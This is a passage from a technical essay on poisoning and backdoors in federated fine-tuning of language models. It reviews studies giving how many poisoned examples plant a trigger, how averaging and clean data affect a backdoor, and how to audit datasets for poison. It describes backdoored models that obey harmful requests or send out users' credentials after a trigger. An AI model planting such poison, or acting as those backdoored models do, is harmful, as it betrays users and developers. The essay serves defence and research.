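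Article 53 of the same law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It usually won't apply to a federation that tunes an existing model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and training a LoRA adapter takes a tiny fraction of that.

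California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further in covering fine-tuning that materially changes a system. Developers of generative AI for the public must post a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include personal information. However, the law doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it could exclude a federated assistant for doctors.

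A developer could comply with either disclosure rule by naming a collection of chat logs and giving its approximate size. That would help outsiders find models trained on a source later found to be poisoned, but it wouldn't identify the contributor who poisoned it.

Neither law divides these duties between a federation's clients and its server. The sensible division follows who has the information:

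| Party | What it should do |
| --- | --- |
| Dataset publisher | Keep contributor IDs, sign each version and publish its hash |
| Client | Check hashes, apply caps, filter the text and keep a record of each example's source |
| Server | Save earlier adapters, record which clients share a source and coordinate withdrawals |
| Organisation that releases the model | Meet the legal duties, using information it obtains from the clients |

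The last row requires contracts, since the organisation that releases the model can't describe data it has never seen. The AI Alliance's form for Project Tapestry is a start, because partners already have to state each dataset's origin. A contract could also require clients to keep contributor IDs and delete a source within a few days of a warning. A hospital can honestly agree to these terms, but not to a guarantee that a million downloaded conversations contain no poison.

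## How many poisoned examples are needed and how many exist

No organisation can promise that its checks catch every poisoned example, so it matters how many it takes to change the shared model. The federated experiments used large amounts of poisoned data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data at every client, and Ye and colleagues gave three of ten clients only harmful examples. Research on ordinary training, where one party holds all the data, has found that far smaller percentages can create backdoors, and some of it suggests that percentages are the wrong measure.

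### Counts in ordinary training

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early count for instruction tuning in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They tried to make a model judge any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive. They trained models on ten tasks with about 500 examples each, added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of the tasks, and tested the models on 13 other tasks. As few as 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, had a consistent effect. Models with three billion and 11 billion parameters called nearly 100% of the negative texts positive. The models went through the data ten times, and more passes made the attack stronger.

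Counting suspicious responses would miss some attacks of this kind. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that changes the instruction, for example by rewriting it in a biblical style, but not the response.

A bigger training set may not protect a model from poisoning, because an attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

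Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what federated clients do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Each training set combined ordinary instructions with equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model saw each example once. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and with none that lacked it.

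Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives a β of about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and 34 for one of 100,000, so a dataset 100 times as large needs only about four more.

The researchers repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset, though this model needed more of them than Llama did. In another experiment, the trigger made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

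The formulas are only rough guides. The one for the German backdoor, (2/n)^(0.9^β), gives 32 to 37 examples for 80% success, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiment. Rounding may explain the gap, since 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 to 63. The Llama formula is less sensitive to rounding, but it cannot exceed 86%, and the run described above reached 96%.

The number needed also depends on the learning rate (the size of each training step). With 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training, and mostly failed when they all came before the clean ones. Federated training spreads them out without any effort from the attacker, because each affected client trains on its poisoned examples again in every round.

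### Why no single count applies to every backdoor

Later work also indicates that the count matters, but gives quite different numbers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using model with four billion parameters to send out the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

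That is more than ten times the count for the German backdoor, probably in part because the behaviour is more complicated. This is also a weaker test of whether the share of poisoned examples matters, because the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. Chance also played a large part near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

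Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data helps keep a backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An ordinary test would have a good chance of exposing the models that misbehaved more often.

The type of attack can matter as much as the number of poisoned examples. In one set of tests in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of at least 99% in two scenarios, while the rate in three others stayed below 8% even when 2% of the data was poisoned. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no simple pattern across models. Llama-3.1-8B readily learned a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests, but a backdoor that made other models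 misclassify text worked on Llama only 2% to 15% of the time.

The figure of 250 documents is also a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining that made an agent run an attacker's command, then trained the agent further on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, a four-billion-parameter agent ran the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was about 10%. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, it was about 93%. Poison in federated instruction tuning enters later, so it has less clean training to survive.

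Harm that needs no trigger may depend more on the percentage of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text when they corrupted a share ε of its pretraining data. The loss of quality was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. But they compared models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of corrupted examples rose with the share, and the experiment can't show which of the two causes the damage.

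### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in *Homeopathic Learning* where clean data makes poison much stronger. The usual debate is whether clean data weakens poison or makes no difference. They told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

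Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists alone give the model no way to tell whether the German-speaking source goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The clean lists share the task but not the name, so the model connects German with the name. They express this in a simple equation for L, the fraction of the trait that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1:

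| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

The equation reproduces the finding that a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. In the experiment, the model began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

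This kind of poison is unusual because the examples don't show the behaviour they teach. A gardening answer that ends with "Happy Tuesday!" teaches the greeting directly, so it may not need the same contrasting examples. But Clarke and colleagues found similar effects with old bird names and mislabelled images of digits, where the bad answers were visible. Their results also suggest another reading of the Llama experiments, in which Souly and colleagues always matched the poisoned examples with refusals of similar requests. Those refusals provide this kind of contrast, but Souly and colleagues never varied their number separately, although they varied the amount of ordinary data a hundredfold.

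In a federation, different clients could hold the poisoned examples and the contrasting clean data. The server might find no backdoor when testing one client's adapter, but one might still develop after averaging, as the clients continue training from the shared adapter. Clarke and colleagues didn't test federated training, and averaging separately trained adapters is not the same as training on mixed data. Still, it would be unwise to clear a client's data just because a model trained on that data alone behaves well.

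### What averaging does to the count

The federated figures are hard to compare with the others because clients may train on the same poisoned example many times. In the *ProtegoFed* experiments, for three of the four question sets, each of the 25 clients has 20 poisoned examples out of 200, which makes 500 out of 5,000 in total. Each client goes through its data once per round for 100 rounds, so the clients train on each poisoned example about 100 times. Together they train on poisoned examples about 50,000 times, compared with 50 to 90 times for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

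The clients train in parallel, and the server averages the results. Suppose that 500 poisoned examples are split evenly among 25 clients, and that each view of an example moves an adapter by the same small amount v towards the backdoor. A single pass over the pooled data moves the adapter by 500v. In a federated round, each client moves its own copy by 20v, and the average of 25 equal moves is still 20v. Over 100 rounds this comes to 2,000v, the same as four passes over the pooled data, because repetition multiplies the effect by 100 and averaging divides it by 25.

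With R rounds, K equal clients and P poisoned examples in total, the whole push is

R × (P / K) × v

If 25 clean clients of the same size join, the number of poisoned examples stays at 500, but the push falls from 2,000v to 1,000v because each affected client's update now has half its former weight. Doubling a pooled dataset with clean examples and training on it once would leave the push at 500v, because the extra examples would add training steps without shrinking the steps on poisoned ones.

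So the rule that only the count matters probably doesn't hold for a federation with a fixed number of rounds, where the total poison ratio seems the better guide. But if the operator doubled the number of rounds in response to the new clients, the push would return to 2,000v, and the clean clients would give no protection. This calculation leaves out, among other things, that each view has less effect once the model has learned the backdoor, and that training on clean data may partly undo the backdoor.

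The table compares the amounts on this basis. The last column treats all the clients' parallel training in a round as a single client's.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of all data | Passes | Total views | Views after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor above 80% | 50–90 | 0.05%–9% | 1 | 50–90 | – |
| Wan and colleagues, consistent effect | 100 | About 2% | 10 | 1,000 | – |
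| Zhao and colleagues, backdoor begins to appear | 100 | About 2% | 100 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Zhao and colleagues, main tests | 500 | 10% | 100 | 50,000 | 2,000 |

The federated backdoor first appears at the same number of poisoned examples as the James Bond attack. It needs ten times as many if every repeated view of an example is counted, but fewer than half as many views after allowing for averaging. None of these comparisons is clearly the right one, because the models, tasks and learning rates differ, and training on one example 100 times is not the same as training on 100 different examples once. A client therefore can't conclude from the GPT-3.5-turbo result that 50 poisoned examples would be enough to backdoor its federation, or from *ProtegoFed* that a poisoning rate under 2% is safe.

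The experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu don't settle the question either, because adding affected clients raised both the number and the share of poisoned examples. A direct test would keep the 500 poisoned examples and add clean clients to raise the total from 25 to 250. If the attack failed after 100 rounds but worked after 1,000, the calculation above would be about right.

### How much poison real data contains

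The researchers added the poison themselves in all these experiments, so the results can't show how common poisoned examples are in real clients' data. Zhao and colleagues write that poisoned samples "may be pervasive" in real datasets, but they offer no measurement.

The evidence on deliberate poisoning mostly concerns whether attackers could do it. Carlini and colleagues and Alber and colleagues estimated its price, but didn't measure how often anyone has poisoned instruction data. A dataset's good reputation offers little reassurance, since a backdoored model works normally for nearly everyone.

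Accidental regularities are easier to count. The template that appears in about 200,000 conversations in the later release of WildChat is far more common than the poisoned examples in any of the fine-tuning attacks. But a regularity is dangerous only if the response is unwanted and not requested in the instruction, and this template includes a request for the style of the responses. An audit that only counted repeated text would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

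Rates of plainly harmful content have been measured. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 2.7% of the conversations with Vicuna-13B contain a flagged reply, so a client that picked 5,000 of them at random would get about 135. The experiments in which harmful data badly damaged safety used much more of it, 30% in the main tests by Ye and colleagues and 40% in FedDetox, so they are poor evidence of what 2.7% would do.

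The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how much of the dataset each client uses. If someone adds 250 poisoned conversations to a log of a million, a client that picks 5,000 conversations at random would get one or two of them. To give that client 100, the attacker would need 20,000 in the log. Writing that many would be a lot of work by hand, but a program could do it easily, as the WildChat template shows. So even if what a model learns depends on the number of poisoned examples it is trained on, that number can depend on their share of the public dataset. A client that selects by topic has less protection, because an attacker can put all the poisoned examples into one topic, such as questions about drug doses.

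### An audit that would supply a rate

The simplest audit is to read a random sample. If a share r of the examples is poisoned, the chance that n random examples include none is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so an auditor who reads n examples and finds none poisoned can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The table shows how many examples the auditor would need to read to rule out various amounts of poison.

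| Poison to rule out | Share | Examples to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 in 5,000 | 2% | 150 |
| 50 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 250 in 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 |

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset matters in practice. If a fixed number is enough, the amount of reading needed to find them grows in proportion to the dataset, while the attacker's work hardly grows. The numbers also hold only if readers recognise every poisoned example they see. If they recognise half, they have to read twice as many examples. A reader who sees one gardening answer that ends with "Happy Tuesday!" may well not suspect it.

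A better audit would look for patterns across examples and measure its own mistakes:

1. Keep whole conversations and contributor IDs, so that the auditors can see whether a user asked for the odd behaviour and whether one account supplied it.
2. Have a program search for features of instructions that strongly predict something in the responses. If 95 of 100 answers about marigolds contain the same greeting and almost no other answers do, the pair goes on a list.
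3. Have people read the list and sort each case into deliberate poison, accidental regularity or harmless convention. They should keep an "unclear" category, since the text often can't reveal anyone's intentions.
4. Train a small model on the data with and without each suspicious group. Following Clarke and colleagues, the rest of the data should stay in the mix, because the group might have no effect alone.
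5. Before the audit, have someone else secretly plant several kinds of known poison in a test copy, including varied wording and subtly false answers. The share that the auditors find shows how much to trust a low result.

If the auditors found four of ten planted backdoors and two real ones, a rough estimate would be five real ones in total. That estimate assumes real attackers use methods similar to the planted ones, which nobody can guarantee. The auditors should therefore report a separate rate for each type of poison, and no rate for types they consistently miss.

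Public datasets are the natural place to start counting poisoned examples, because anyone can read them and one audit covers every client that has a file with the same hash. Clients' private records are harder to audit because each client would have to run the search itself and send the server only totals, such as the number of examples it checked and the number it confirmed as poisoned. The server could use those totals to calculate the unknown poisoning rate without any client revealing its text, although the count would still miss patterns too rare for any single client to notice.
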